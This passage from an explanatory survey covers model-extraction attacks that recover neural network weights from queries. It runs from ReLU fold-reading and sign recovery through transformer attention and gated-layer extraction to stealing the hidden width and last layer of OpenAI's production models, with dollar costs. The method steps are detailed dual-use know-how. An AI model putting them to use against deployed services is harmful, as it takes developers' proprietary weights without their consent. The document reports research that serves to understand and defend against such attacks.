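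Non-unique weights can therefore occur without non-unique explanations, and vice versa. The fiber of f contains infinitely many weight settings, but one description fits them all: one neuron switches on above 1/3 and changes the slope by 6, and another switches off above 4 and changes it by 5. The XOR network has a single known set of weights but tens of thousands of explanations, so recovering a network's exact weights would not help choose among them.

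Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies, including the pragmatic one that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the network does and helps people control it. Wu and coauthors made a similar argument in 2024, after critics warned that a popular intervention method could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the network works. They answered that the method's explanations still helped people predict and control the network. This reply is reasonable for steering a network on familiar inputs, but less reassuring when two explanations predict different behavior on untested inputs.

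Another reply is to set stricter standards. The circuits only had to give the right true-or-false answer, so circuits with different numerical outputs could all count as perfect. Requiring the same numbers would probably exclude many of them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They found that preferring the simplest circuit didn't single out one explanation, and VPD's test wouldn't always do so either. If the right answer can be produced by either of two neurons alone or by both together, a circuit with just one of them passes the test, whichever one it is.

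Results from tiny logic networks may also have little bearing on large models. As a partial check, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and exhaustively searched its last few layers, which were small enough to allow this. They found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. Such a count is infeasible for a language model, so nobody knows how many explanations of one would pass the same tests.

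## Experiments recovering feedforward weights from queries

The uniqueness theorems assume exact outputs for every possible input. Someone attacking a real network gets finitely many rounded outputs and needs a procedure for turning them into weights. For the two-neuron network f, six queries are enough if two of them land on each straight piece of the graph:

| Piece | Outputs | Line through them |
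| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | f(−1) = 25, f(0) = 20 | 20 − 5x |
| Middle | f(1) = 19, f(2) = 20 | x + 18 |
| Right | f(5) = 28, f(6) = 34 | 6x − 2 |

The folds are at x = 1/3, where the left and middle lines meet, and at x = 4, where the middle and right lines meet. The slope jumps by 6 at the first fold and by 5 at the second.

Only falling neurons are on at the far left. The slope there is −5, so the neuron at 4 falls and the neuron at 1/3 rises, and the attacker can write f as

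6·ReLU(x − 1/3) + 5·ReLU(4 − x)

The attacker can't tell from the outputs how each jump divides between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, so they can set the incoming weights to 1 and −1. That leaves four numbers that symmetry doesn't help find: two fold positions and two jumps. Symmetry saves even less work in larger networks, because rescaling removes only one number per hidden neuron.

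### From one fold to a whole layer

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended this kind of reading to many inputs and several layers. They assume a ReLU network of known architecture that computes with 64-bit numbers, and an attacker who can submit any input and see the full numerical output. The attack has five steps:

1. Search along random lines for points where the output's slope changes. Each such point lies on a fold.
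2. Measure the slope in every input direction on both sides of the fold. The difference between the two sides is a multiple of one neuron's incoming weights.
3. Calculate the bias, using the fact that the neuron's weighted sum is zero on the fold.
4. Determine the sign of the unknown multiple.
5. Once the layer is complete, compute its activations for any input and attack the rest of the network, which now has one layer fewer.

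For example, the fold of the neuron 2·ReLU(3x − 6y + 3) passes through the point (1, 1). Crossing the fold changes the slopes by 6 in the x direction and −12 in the y direction, or by −6 and 12 when crossing the other way. The incoming weights are therefore in the ratio 1 to −2. If they are scaled to 1 and −2, the bias must be 1, because the ReLU's input is zero on the fold and 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. The attacker now knows that the incoming weights and bias are some multiple, possibly negative, of (1, −2, 1).

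In a deep network, the attacker must also determine which layer a fold belongs to. Two points on the same first-layer fold give the same weights because the fold is flat, while two points on a deeper fold usually give different weights because it bends. Weights that turn up repeatedly therefore belong to the first layer.

Hidden layers are harder to recover because the attacker can't choose their inputs freely. On average, about half of the previous layer's neurons are off at any point, and a weight that multiplies zero doesn't affect the output, so each point gives only some of a neuron's weights. If one point gives (2, 4, ?) and another gives (?, 2, 3), doubling the second makes them agree on the middle entry, and together they give (2, 4, 6).

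The attack used about 3 million queries to recover a 784-128-1 network trained on MNIST digits in under an hour. The largest error in any weight was about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, compared with about 0.3 for Jagielski and colleagues' earlier attack on a network of the same size. The attack also recovered a 10-20-20-1 network with about 140,000 queries, where Rolnick and Kording's method had failed in ten attempts. The deepest network had three hidden layers, with 20, 10 and 10 neurons.

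Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024) report in *Sequencing the Neurome* that they could not reproduce the MNIST result. The code published by Carlini and colleagues worked for them on smaller networks, but with 784 inputs it ran for several hours and then crashed.

### One sign per neuron

The fourth step was the main obstacle. A positive factor only rescales a ReLU neuron, but a negative one makes it active on the wrong side of its fold, so the attacker has to find one more bit per neuron, its sign. This problem doesn't arise for tanh neurons, because flipping their signs is a symmetry.

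If a layer is narrow enough, the attacker can change the input so that one neuron's sum moves away from zero while the layer's other sums stay fixed. The output changes only if this activates the neuron. In wider layers, Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab et al., 2023) replaced this search with a statistical test. From a point on a neuron's fold, the test moves the input slightly in the direction that changes that neuron's sum the most relative to the other neurons' sums, and then in the opposite direction. On the inactive side, ReLU blocks the neuron's contribution, so the output usually changes less. The other neurons can make the result wrong at any one point, so the method takes a vote over 200 points. With special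 methods for the first and last hidden layers, it found all 2,048 signs in a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

The experiment started from weights that were already correct up to sign, so it did not recover the classifier completely. Foerster and coauthors later found that recovering those unsigned weights was the bottleneck, and that this step failed beyond the third layer.

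Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) identified two reasons in *Navigating the Deep*. First, some neurons in the previous layer may be off at every point collected for a fold, which leaves too few equations to determine all the weights. Second, a fold from a later layer can look like one from the layer under attack. For example, if the same second-layer neurons are on at every point collected for a third-layer fold, the third-layer neuron's sum is a fixed linear function of the second layer's inputs, just as a second-layer neuron's sum would be.

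An attack that collected more informative points and filtered out later folds recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, using only queries. The copy's output was within 0.036 percent of the original's on 73 percent of the input space. The network in the sign experiment also had eight hidden layers, but with 256 neurons each.

### Recovery from class labels

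Many services return only a label, such as "dog" or "cat". Labels don't show the output's slope, so most folds are invisible, but a fold can bend the boundary between two labels. Suppose a classifier answers "dog" wherever y is greater than 2·ReLU(x − 1) and "cat" elsewhere. The boundary is flat up to x = 1 and then rises with slope 2. An attacker can locate points on the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between a "dog" input and a "cat" input. The attacker can then follow the boundary to the bend, which is where the neuron switches on.

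Labels also constrain the weights less. Doubling every class's score, or adding the same amount to all of them, never changes which score is highest, so the attacker can recover the output layer only up to such changes.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gave the first method for recovering weights from output labels alone. Its running time grows exponentially, and it was tested on networks with at most four hidden neurons. Weeks later, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) presented a polynomial-time method based on bends in the decision boundary.

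On each side of a bend, the attacker measures the direction perpendicular to the boundary. For a first-layer neuron, the vector of incoming weights lies in the plane spanned by these two directions. A second bend from the same neuron gives another plane, and the line where the planes meet gives the weights up to a constant factor. Carlini and colleagues reported recovering a CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden neurons this way.

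That result needs a large qualification, because the experiment used more than labels. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) lists the places where the published code reads the network's scores, gradients, hidden activations and even true weights. When Biswas, Ojha and colleagues turned off only the access to scores in their version of the code, it recovered 24 of a tiny network's 256 weight directions, down from 142. A later update to the 2024 paper demonstrated the attack with labels alone, but on an untrained, artificial network whose weights made the signs easy to find.

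The original method for finding a neuron's sign from labels walked along the boundary in both directions from a bend until a neuron in a later layer switched. The walk on the active side usually reaches a switch sooner, but the difference is small. In deep layers of one network, a single comparison was right only about 53 percent of the time. At that rate, a majority vote over 200 independent comparisons would still give the wrong sign for about one neuron in five.

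Two papers from September 2026 avoid the walk. A neuron adds a multiple of its incoming weights to the vector perpendicular to the boundary on its active side, and nothing on its inactive side. This vector therefore tends to line up more closely with the neuron's weights on the active side.

In *Normal Alignment*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) raised the accuracy of a single comparison in deep layers to about 70 percent. They combined their method with a system of linear equations to find all 512 signs in a network with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons each. As in the 2023 sign experiment, they assumed that the unsigned weights and all earlier layers were known.

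In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) carried out the whole attack on trained networks using only the labels the networks output. The networks had 784 inputs, ten classes and four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The attack found every neuron except those that were active on at most 1 percent of random inputs. The researchers then matched the recovered neurons to the originals and scaled each neuron's incoming weights to length 1. After this, the largest error for any hidden neuron was about 9 × 10⁻⁶.

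The copied networks gave the same label as the originals on 98.5 to 100 percent of test inputs, which were random noise rather than images. The lowest figure came from a network in which the attack had found all 64 hidden neurons, so missing neurons can't have caused the disagreement there. Small numerical errors are a more likely cause.

| Attack | Output used | Hidden layers | Help beyond queries |
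| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | Numbers | 1 of 128 | None |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Numbers | 8 of 256 | Unsigned weights |
| Liu and colleagues | Numbers | 8 of 8 | None |
| Carlini and colleagues (2024) | Labels | 3 of 256, 1 of 64 | Internal values and weights |
| Tang and colleagues | Labels | 8 of 64 | Unsigned weights and earlier layers |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels | 6 of 16 | None |

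### Where reading folds fails

**Number of queries.** Ito and colleagues needed about 5.3 billion labels for each network with four hidden layers and 106 billion for each with six. Collecting 106 billion labels at a thousand queries per second would take more than three years. The four-layer networks have 13,546 parameters, so the attack used about 390,000 labels per parameter. The 2020 attack on the 784-128-1 network used only about 30 numerical outputs per parameter, but that network had just one hidden layer.

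The researchers used nearly all the labels to find and measure bends, at about 265,000 labels per bend. The deeper networks required more labels because the researchers collected 400,000 bends instead of 20,000. Sorting the bends by neuron is also slow. Comparing every pair among a million bends would take weeks, and *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a faster way to group them.

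A neuron that is always off has no fold, but it doesn't affect the output either. One that is almost always off can affect the output on rare inputs, and random searches are likely to miss it.

A neuron that is almost always active is a bigger problem for label-only attacks. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) shows that one such neuron can stop the attack from reaching the next layer. Seeing the neuron switch becomes exponentially harder with depth, so the attack doesn't always run in polynomial time. The paper's remedy uses the fact that the neuron acts linearly while active, so its weights combine with those of the next layer and affect that layer's folds. This case may be uncommon in practice, since Canales-Martínez and colleagues found always-active neurons only before training, and the 2026 label-only experiments found none.

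**Weights that a fold doesn't reveal.** Take the second-layer neuron

ReLU(ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(x − 5) − 1)

It switches on at x = 1, where the first-layer neuron with weight 3 is still off, so the fold contains no information about the 3, even though that weight affects the output for every x above 5. Ito and colleagues recover such weights from folds in the following layer. This kind of gap is one reason Biswas and colleagues tested Leaky ReLU, which passes on a small fraction of a negative sum instead of replacing it with zero. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest synthetic network, they recovered 51 to 57 neurons with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU. But they used the true weights to decide which Leaky ReLU candidates to accept, so an attacker without them might do worse.

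Rounding errors have a large effect on weight recovery because the attacker measures changes of slope by comparing outputs at nearby inputs. In the 2020 attack, an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover. Carlini and colleagues added a refinement step that doubles the number of correct digits. According to *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025), this step fails for some neurons in larger networks, including ReLU networks, which prevents the recovery of deeper layers.

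*Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) uses several outputs at once to recover the unsigned weights, partly because of these precision problems. In November 2026, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* still judged that query attacks do not apply to its larger image networks, which use 16-bit arithmetic.

### Recovery by training

An attacker can also train a second network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the original, the teacher. This doesn't require folds, so it also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh. But a student can match the teacher's outputs without having the same weights. When Biswas and colleagues stopped their sign-finding step from reading the true weights, the signs became less accurate, but the finished copy's predictions still closely matched the original's.

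Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024) found in *Expand-and-Cluster* that students with the teacher's architecture often get stuck during training. For example, two student neurons may match the same teacher neuron and leave another unmatched, and there may be no small change to the weights that fixes this. For a teacher with four inputs and four hidden neurons, none of 20 same-size students reached zero error.

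Larger students do better because they are more degenerate. Their extra neurons can duplicate a teacher neuron or cancel one another, so many more weight settings compute the teacher's function. According to earlier work by Şimşek and coauthors, the number of these solutions grows faster with width than the number of points where training can get stuck.

If a larger student matches the teacher exactly, every teacher neuron must appear in it at least once. Suppose a teacher neuron has incoming weights (1, 2) and an outgoing weight of 3. One student might contain two neurons with incoming weights (1, 2) and outgoing weights 1 and 2, plus a canceling pair with incoming weights (7, −4) and outgoing weights 5 and −5. Another might copy the teacher neuron once and have a canceling pair with incoming weights (−2, 9), so the only incoming weights the two students share are (1, 2).

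Expand-and-Cluster uses this to separate copies from leftovers:

1. Increase the student's width until training brings the error close to zero.
2. Train several students of that width from different random starting weights.
3. Group neurons from all the students by their incoming weights. Keep large, tight groups and reduce each to one neuron.
4. If hidden layers remain, feed the recovered layer's outputs to new students and repeat.
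5. Fine-tune the assembled network.

A ReLU student may learn a neuron with the wrong sign and compensate with a linear function, so the method fits a linear correction after each layer. The corrected network can match the teacher's function even when some neurons have the wrong sign.

With students four times as wide as their teachers, the method identified 118 of 150 synthetic teachers designed to be difficult, and it found the right number of neurons in 111 of those 118. It also recovered a tanh network with 128 hidden neurons trained on MNIST. The copy had about 4 percent extra neurons, and its incoming weights typically pointed within about one degree of the originals. For a ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10, the method returned nearly twice the original 64 neurons. The deepest MNIST example had three hidden layers of 30 neurons, and its copy had four extra neurons in the last hidden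 layer.

A copy with extra neurons is at best a functionally equivalent recovery, and these copies matched the outputs only approximately. However, the attacker doesn't need to know the layer widths, and can query an MNIST network with pictures of clothing instead of digits, but needs numerical scores rather than labels. The main difficulty is training, because the copies become recognizable only when the students' error is very low, which takes a lot of computation for larger networks.

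Goldfeder and colleagues showed that students the same size as the teacher can recover its weights if the attacker chooses the queries well. They trained a group of students, searched for inputs on which the students disagreed most, asked the teacher for its outputs on those inputs, and continued training. Their largest network had 3,072 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and 100 outputs, or 1.6 million parameters. With 5.5 million queries, they recovered every parameter to within 0.0001, after allowing for reordering and rescaling of neurons. They achieved similar accuracy on a network with five hidden layers.

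The two studies used different teachers, so their results don't directly conflict. Martinelli and colleagues note that teachers with random incoming weights are easy to recover because the neurons' weight vectors are nearly perpendicular. Goldfeder and colleagues assume that the teacher started from standard random weights and then learned by gradient descent, which may leave it closer to this easy case.

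The method works best on networks that narrow gradually from input to output. It sometimes fails when the layers narrow too quickly or too slowly, and it works particularly poorly on networks that narrow and then widen again. In the most common failure, the average error falls for a while and then levels off, while the largest error doesn't fall at all.

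## Experiments recovering transformer components from queries

The main attacks on ReLU networks rely on finding folds, but an attention head has none because softmax is smooth. The target also differs, because queries can reveal a head's products QKᵀ and VO but not their separate factors. Knowing these products is enough to copy the head.

In 2026 several groups worked out how to recover the products, first for one head and later for a complete transformer block. They assumed that the attacker can submit token vectors with any values instead of text.

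### One attention head

Bhattamishra and colleagues start with an attention head that returns a single number for the last token of a sequence. VO then reduces to a vector v, and each token x contributes x·v, weighted by the attention it gets.

If the sequence has only one token, that token gets all the attention and the output is x·v, whatever QKᵀ is. One query per coordinate therefore gives v. With two tokens, the attention weights depend only on the difference between the two scores. Suppose v = (2, 1) and the attacker submits the tokens (2, 0) and (1, 0), whose values are 4 and 2. If the output is 3.5, the first token got 75 percent of the attention and the second got 25 percent, which under softmax means their scores differ by log 3, or about 1.10. Since the tokens differ by (1, 0) and the last token is (1, 0), this difference is the top-left entry of QKᵀ, apart from the fixed scaling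 constant.

Recovering every entry this way takes d² + d queries for a model of width d, or about 16.8 million when d is 4,096. But QKᵀ has low rank because a head is much narrower than the model. The researchers prove that it is enough to make a number of queries proportional to the head width times the model width. For a head width of 128, that product is about 524,000.

Small errors in the output matter most when one token gets nearly all the attention. An error of 0.00005 can change the calculated score difference by 0.7 when that token's share is 0.9999, but by only 0.0002 when its share is 0.5. Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore choose queries that keep the shares away from 0 and 1. They prove that approximate outputs are then enough for approximate recovery, provided the weights satisfy some conditions on their size.

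### Several heads and repeated tokens

When there are several heads, the attacker sees only the sum of their outputs, and no query can reveal how heads with the same QKᵀ divide their combined value weights. In *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, Kim and Kim (2026) therefore merge such heads by adding their value weights, and drop a merged head if the sum is zero. They prove that the outputs on three-token sequences determine all the remaining heads.

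The recovery method uses longer sequences. The attacker submits one token q + u followed by m copies of q. Within a head, all the copies get the same score. Let r = exp(s₁ − s₀), where s₁ is the first token's score and s₀ is the score of each copy. The first token then gets a share r/(m + r) of the attention. If its value exceeds that of a copy by c, the head's output is c·r/(m + r) higher than for a query containing q alone.

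Suppose one head has r = 2 and c = 3, and another has r = 4 and c = 1. Together they raise the output by

6/(m + 2) + 4/(m + 4) = (10m + 32)/(m² + 6m + 8)

For m = 1, 2, 3 and 4, this is 2.8, 2.167, 1.771 and 1.5. The attacker knows the form of the fraction but not the numbers 10, 32, 6 and 8, and four outputs are enough to solve for them. The fraction's poles, where its denominator is zero, are at m = −2 and m = −4, which gives r = 2 and r = 4. The attacker can't submit a negative number of copies of a token, but the outputs for positive m determine the poles at negative m, just as a tanh network's outputs on real inputs determine its poles at complex ones. For H heads, the attacker needs 2H outputs.

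Each such calculation gives the heads in no particular order, so the attacker also has to match them across calculations. Suppose displacement u gives score differences of 0.7 and 1.4, and displacement u′ gives 0.2 and 0.5. Each head's score difference for u + u′ is the sum of its differences for u and u′. If u + u′ gives 1.2 and 1.6, then 0.7 and 0.5 belong to the same head. If it gives 0.9 and 1.9, then 0.7 and 0.2 do.

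For a model with H heads and width d, the whole algorithm takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, none longer than 2H + 1 tokens. With 32 heads and a width of 4,096, that is about 2.1 billion queries. The algorithm recovers every distinct head with probability one if the outputs and calculations are exact.

Poles are very sensitive to rounding. If we round the four outputs in the example to 2.80, 2.17, 1.77 and 1.50 and repeat the calculation, we get r = 2.45 and r = −3.53 instead of 2 and 4, even though r cannot be negative. Kim and Kim prove that when the error in the outputs is small enough, the error in the recovered weights is at most a constant times as large. But the constant depends on the model, and they construct two-head examples to show that it can be arbitrarily large. Their implementation calculates with many more digits than ordinary computer arithmetic.

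Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models*, tested a similar attack in finite precision. They recovered a tiny model, with six heads and eight coordinates per token, to an accuracy of 2⁻⁵¹ (about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶), which is close to the limit of 64-bit numbers.

A feed-forward layer after the attention hides the heads' outputs. If it uses ReLU and has no biases, the attacker can get around it by submitting each sequence twice, the second time with every token negated. Each attention score multiplies two tokens, so negating them all leaves the scores unchanged but flips the sign of the attention output. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the difference between the two results is a linear function of the attention output. With biases, this linearity is lost. For example, ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(−z + 1) is 1 at z = 0.5 and 4 at z = 3, so it isn't proportional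 to z. Wang and colleagues found a way to handle biases when the attention layer has a single head.

### Gated feed-forward layers

Gated units, which compute φ(x·g)·(x·u)·w, have no folds either, because the usual φ(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is smooth. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) recovers these units from the curvature of the layer's output and from pairs of opposite inputs.

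A unit's output is linear in x·u, so its matrix of second derivatives contains terms in ggᵀ and in guᵀ + ugᵀ, but none in uuᵀ. The attacker estimates this matrix at many points by comparing outputs at nearby inputs. The matrices are all combinations of the same terms, and the attacker searches such combinations for matrices of the form ggᵀ, which give the directions of the gate weights but not their lengths or signs.

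Opposite inputs separate the sign from everything else. Take a unit with one input whose output is φ(gx)·3x:

| Gate weight g | Output at 1 | Output at −1 | Half the sum | Half the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5.28 | 0.72 | 3 | 2.28 |
| −2 | −0.72 | −5.28 | −3 | 2.28 |

Half the difference is the same for both signs, so the attacker can use it to fit the lengths and the other weights before knowing any signs. This quantity grows with the square of the gate's length when the inputs are tiny and in proportion to the length when they are large, so comparing the two cases gives the length. The half-sums then provide linear equations for the signs. Unlike the early attacks on wide ReLU layers, this method does not have to search through every combination of signs.

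Shi and Fu tested the method on trained weights from several families of open models, including Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma, and Llama. With high-precision arithmetic, they recovered parts of six Qwen layers, covering all 1,024 inputs and 128 of the outputs. The median error of the copies' outputs was between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 9 × 10⁻⁶ of the output's size. They also recovered a full Gemma layer with 1,152 inputs and outputs, and all 8,192 gate directions of a Llama layer restricted to 256 input coordinates. In four configurations where the target ran at lower precision, the median error rose to between 0.3 and 4.6 percent.

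The researchers also tried to recover the exact stored weights. Queries can't determine how a unit's scale is divided between u and w. But stored weights lie on a grid of allowed values, and most scales would put them off it. The researchers therefore chose the scale at which rounding to the grid changed the weights least. GPT-6-Astra used the same kind of clue to recover a hidden network. This method didn't reproduce every stored weight in any of the four lower-precision tests.

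In all these tests, the attacker had direct access to the layer's inputs and outputs. Shi and Fu say that obtaining these from a complete model's outputs is an unsolved problem.

### A complete block

Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, solve this problem for a model with one block. The block has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, each with RMSNorm before it and a skip connection around it. The feed-forward layer is either gated without biases or ReLU with biases. The attacker sees only the final vector of the last token. The attack has four stages:

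1. **Sum of the heads.** In a one-token query, every head gives the token its full attention, so the attention output depends only on the sum of the heads' VO products. For a gated layer, the attacker uses such tiny inputs that the feed-forward output, which shrinks faster than its input, is negligible. For a ReLU layer, the attacker submits some copies of a token followed by zeros. Ending with a zero token makes the attention uniform, so doubling the number of copies doubles the attention output. RMSNorm keeps the feed-forward input almost the same, so nearly all of the change in the block's output comes from attention.
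2. **Feed-forward layer.** Once the sum is known, the attacker can calculate what enters the feed-forward layer in any one-token query, and subtract to find what comes out. A student network with extra hidden units learns from these pairs, as in Expand-and-Cluster, and the attacker uses it to find the original units.
3. **Separate heads.** The attacker can now work backward from the block's outputs for a sequence and its negation to the attention output. Specially arranged tokens then separate the heads. For example, some pairs of queries cancel the contributions of all heads but one.
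4. **Refinement.** The attacker adjusts all the recovered weights together to fit the outputs of the complete block.

All 72 recovery runs, on blocks of five sizes, succeeded. The largest gated block had a width of 256, eight heads and 1,049,088 weights. Recovering it took 268,088 queries in most number formats, or 0.26 per weight. The largest ReLU block had 788,224 weights and took 0.47 queries per weight. These figures are low because each query returns 256 numbers, so recovering the gated block still took about 65 returned numbers per weight. The smallest blocks return only 16 numbers per query and took up to 6.8 queries per weight.

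The relative errors for the largest gated block depended on the arithmetic in which the target ran:

| Target's number format | Largest error from rounding one number | Error of the worst head | Error of the block's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64-bit | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 32-bit | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
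| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 8.2 × 10⁻³ |

The output errors are only about 2 to 20 times the error from rounding a single number. Part of the output error comes from rounding in the target model, which even a perfect copy running at higher precision would not reproduce.

Low precision rules out some earlier techniques. Just above 1, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, so a small step in the input may not change the output, and comparing nearby points gives mostly noise. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by fitting the student network to widely spaced inputs and calculating its curvature instead of the target's. They also avoid calculating poles.

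A copy can match the outputs well while some of its weights are less accurate. In the ReLU blocks running in bfloat16, the worst neuron was off by 3 to 9 percent, depending on the size of the block, while the output error stayed below 1 percent. Neighboring bfloat16 numbers differ by at most 0.8 percent, so errors this large make it impossible to determine which number the model stored. The attack therefore recovers the weights up to symmetry only approximately.

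### Several layers

Zheng and colleagues also describe a concurrent attack on transformers with more than one layer, which Xiaoen Lin and coauthors published in November 2026 as *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multilayer Transformers*. It separates the layers by changing the scale of the inputs, and recovers functionally equivalent copies of small synthetic models with gated layers and rotary encoding. The attacker must know the rotary encoding and sees the final residual vector of every token, not just the last. The experiments ran the target in 128-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 34 decimal digits, so they don't show whether the attack would work at the precision of deployed models.

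The single-block attack has an advantage over attacks that use text because the attacker submits and receives vectors in the residual stream's own coordinates, so rotating the stream would change the outputs. Those coordinates are hidden from an attacker who sends and receives text, which makes the rotation a symmetry again.

### If the model serves text

A user of a text service can submit only tokens, not arbitrary vectors. Llama-2, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and looks up a fixed vector for each. The user can't negate a token's vector, shrink it, set it to zero or add a small displacement to it, which rules out almost every query described above. The user can still repeat a token, but with rotary encoding, copies at different positions generally get different scores, so the formula r/(m + r) no longer holds. An outsider also may not know the token vectors, which are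 themselves weights.

A token also contains much less information than an output vector. One token chosen from 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, while a vector of 256 bfloat16 numbers can hold up to 4,096. Some services have also returned token probabilities, which researchers have used to recover the output layers of commercial models. An attacker targeting an earlier layer would also have to work backward through every layer after it, and could control its input only through the layers before it.

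Knowing the architecture is a milder assumption. Developers of open models publish it, and Kim and Kim's method needs only an upper limit on the number of heads. A wrong guess about the activation function or the number format might do more harm, but Shi and Fu didn't test this.

Zheng and colleagues drew all their target weights at random, so the heads and neurons were probably quite different from one another, as they are in random feedforward teachers, which are easy to recover. Training may produce nearly identical heads, and telling those apart by their outputs would take much greater precision. Zheng and colleagues leave trained models, position encodings and grouped-query attention to future work. Shi and Fu's method worked on trained gated layers, which is encouraging for an attacker, although it was tested only on layers in isolation.

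In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li and Wang (2026) recovered weights from two small trained language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, with about a dollar's worth of queries. The recovered weights differed from the originals by 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² in the L1 norm, which measures absolute differences. Their attacker saw the models' internal activations in shuffled order, which an ordinary text service doesn't reveal. For models like these, limited access seems to protect the weights more than any effect of training does.

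## What has been recovered from deployed language models

Commercial language models accept only text, which rules out most of the queries used in the transformer experiments. In 2024 two research groups showed that some services still revealed the width of a model's hidden state and, up to a change of coordinates, its last layer of weights.

### What the scores reveal

The last layer multiplies the final hidden state g by an output matrix W, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The product gW gives one score per token. Suppose g has two entries and the vocabulary has three tokens, with the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The hidden state (3, 4) gives the scores 3, 4 and 7, and (5, 0) gives 5, 0 and 5. The third score is always the sum of the first two, so the possible lists of scores fill only a plane in three-dimensional space.

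Real vocabularies are also larger than hidden states. Meta's LLaMA 7B has 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so its lists of token scores span at most 4,096 of 32,000 dimensions. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this limit to find hidden widths. If each row of a matrix Q holds the scores for one prompt, then Q = HW, where the rows of H are the hidden states, so the rank of Q can't exceed the width. With enough prompts, the rank equals the width if H and W have full rank. Rounding errors can raise the rank above the width, so the researchers counted the singular values of Q before the sharpest drop.

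The method estimated the width of five out of six open models to within 1. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but appeared to have 757. Its hidden states vary so little in about a dozen directions that, at ordinary precision, the variation can't be distinguished from rounding error. The method therefore counts only the dimensions in which the hidden states vary detectably.

Noise affects the width estimate much less than the estimate of W. In a toy model of width 64, Khilar still found the right width after adding noise as large as the scores, but the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise.

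The space of possible score lists determines W only up to multiplication by an invertible matrix, so recovering W itself takes one more step. The rows of W span that space, and any other basis has the form GW for some invertible matrix G. In the small example, doubling the first row of W gives the columns (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1). If the first entry of every hidden state is also halved, the scores stay the same: (3, 4) becomes (1.5, 4), which still gives 3, 4 and 7.

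### From an invertible matrix to a rotation

Normalization rules out most of these alternatives. If we fold the gains into W, it gives every hidden state the same length just before the last layer. In the example, (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5. The altered hidden states, (1.5, 4) and (2.5, 0), have lengths of about 4.3 and 2.5, so they can't have come from a normalization step. Rotations and reflections remain possible because only they preserve every length.

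The hidden states lie on a sphere, and W turns the sphere into an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's shape determines W up to a rotation or reflection. For a model of width 1,024, this reduces the undetermined dimensions from 1,048,576 to 523,776. Because the residual stream allows such rotations, the scores can't be used to determine which rotation or reflection the original model has.

At width 1,024, fitting the ellipsoid requires 525,825 lists of scores, while finding the span requires slightly more than 1,024. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the ellipsoid fit only on Pythia-14M, a very small open model, and consider it prohibitive for large production models. Their results on commercial models therefore leave an invertible matrix unknown, so they fall short of recovery up to symmetry.

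They also suggest that an attacker could narrow down W if the weights are stored in 4 or 8 bits, because most rotated versions of W would contain values that the coarse storage grid doesn't allow. Finding a version that fits the grid is NP-hard in general, although particular cases may be easier. Even if the attacker found one, the original order of the hidden state's entries would remain unknown, because reordering them keeps the weights on the grid.

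### Results on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission to test five of its models and deleted the data afterward. OpenAI confirmed that the researchers had recovered the correct width for all five models but asked them not to publish two of the widths.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
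| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
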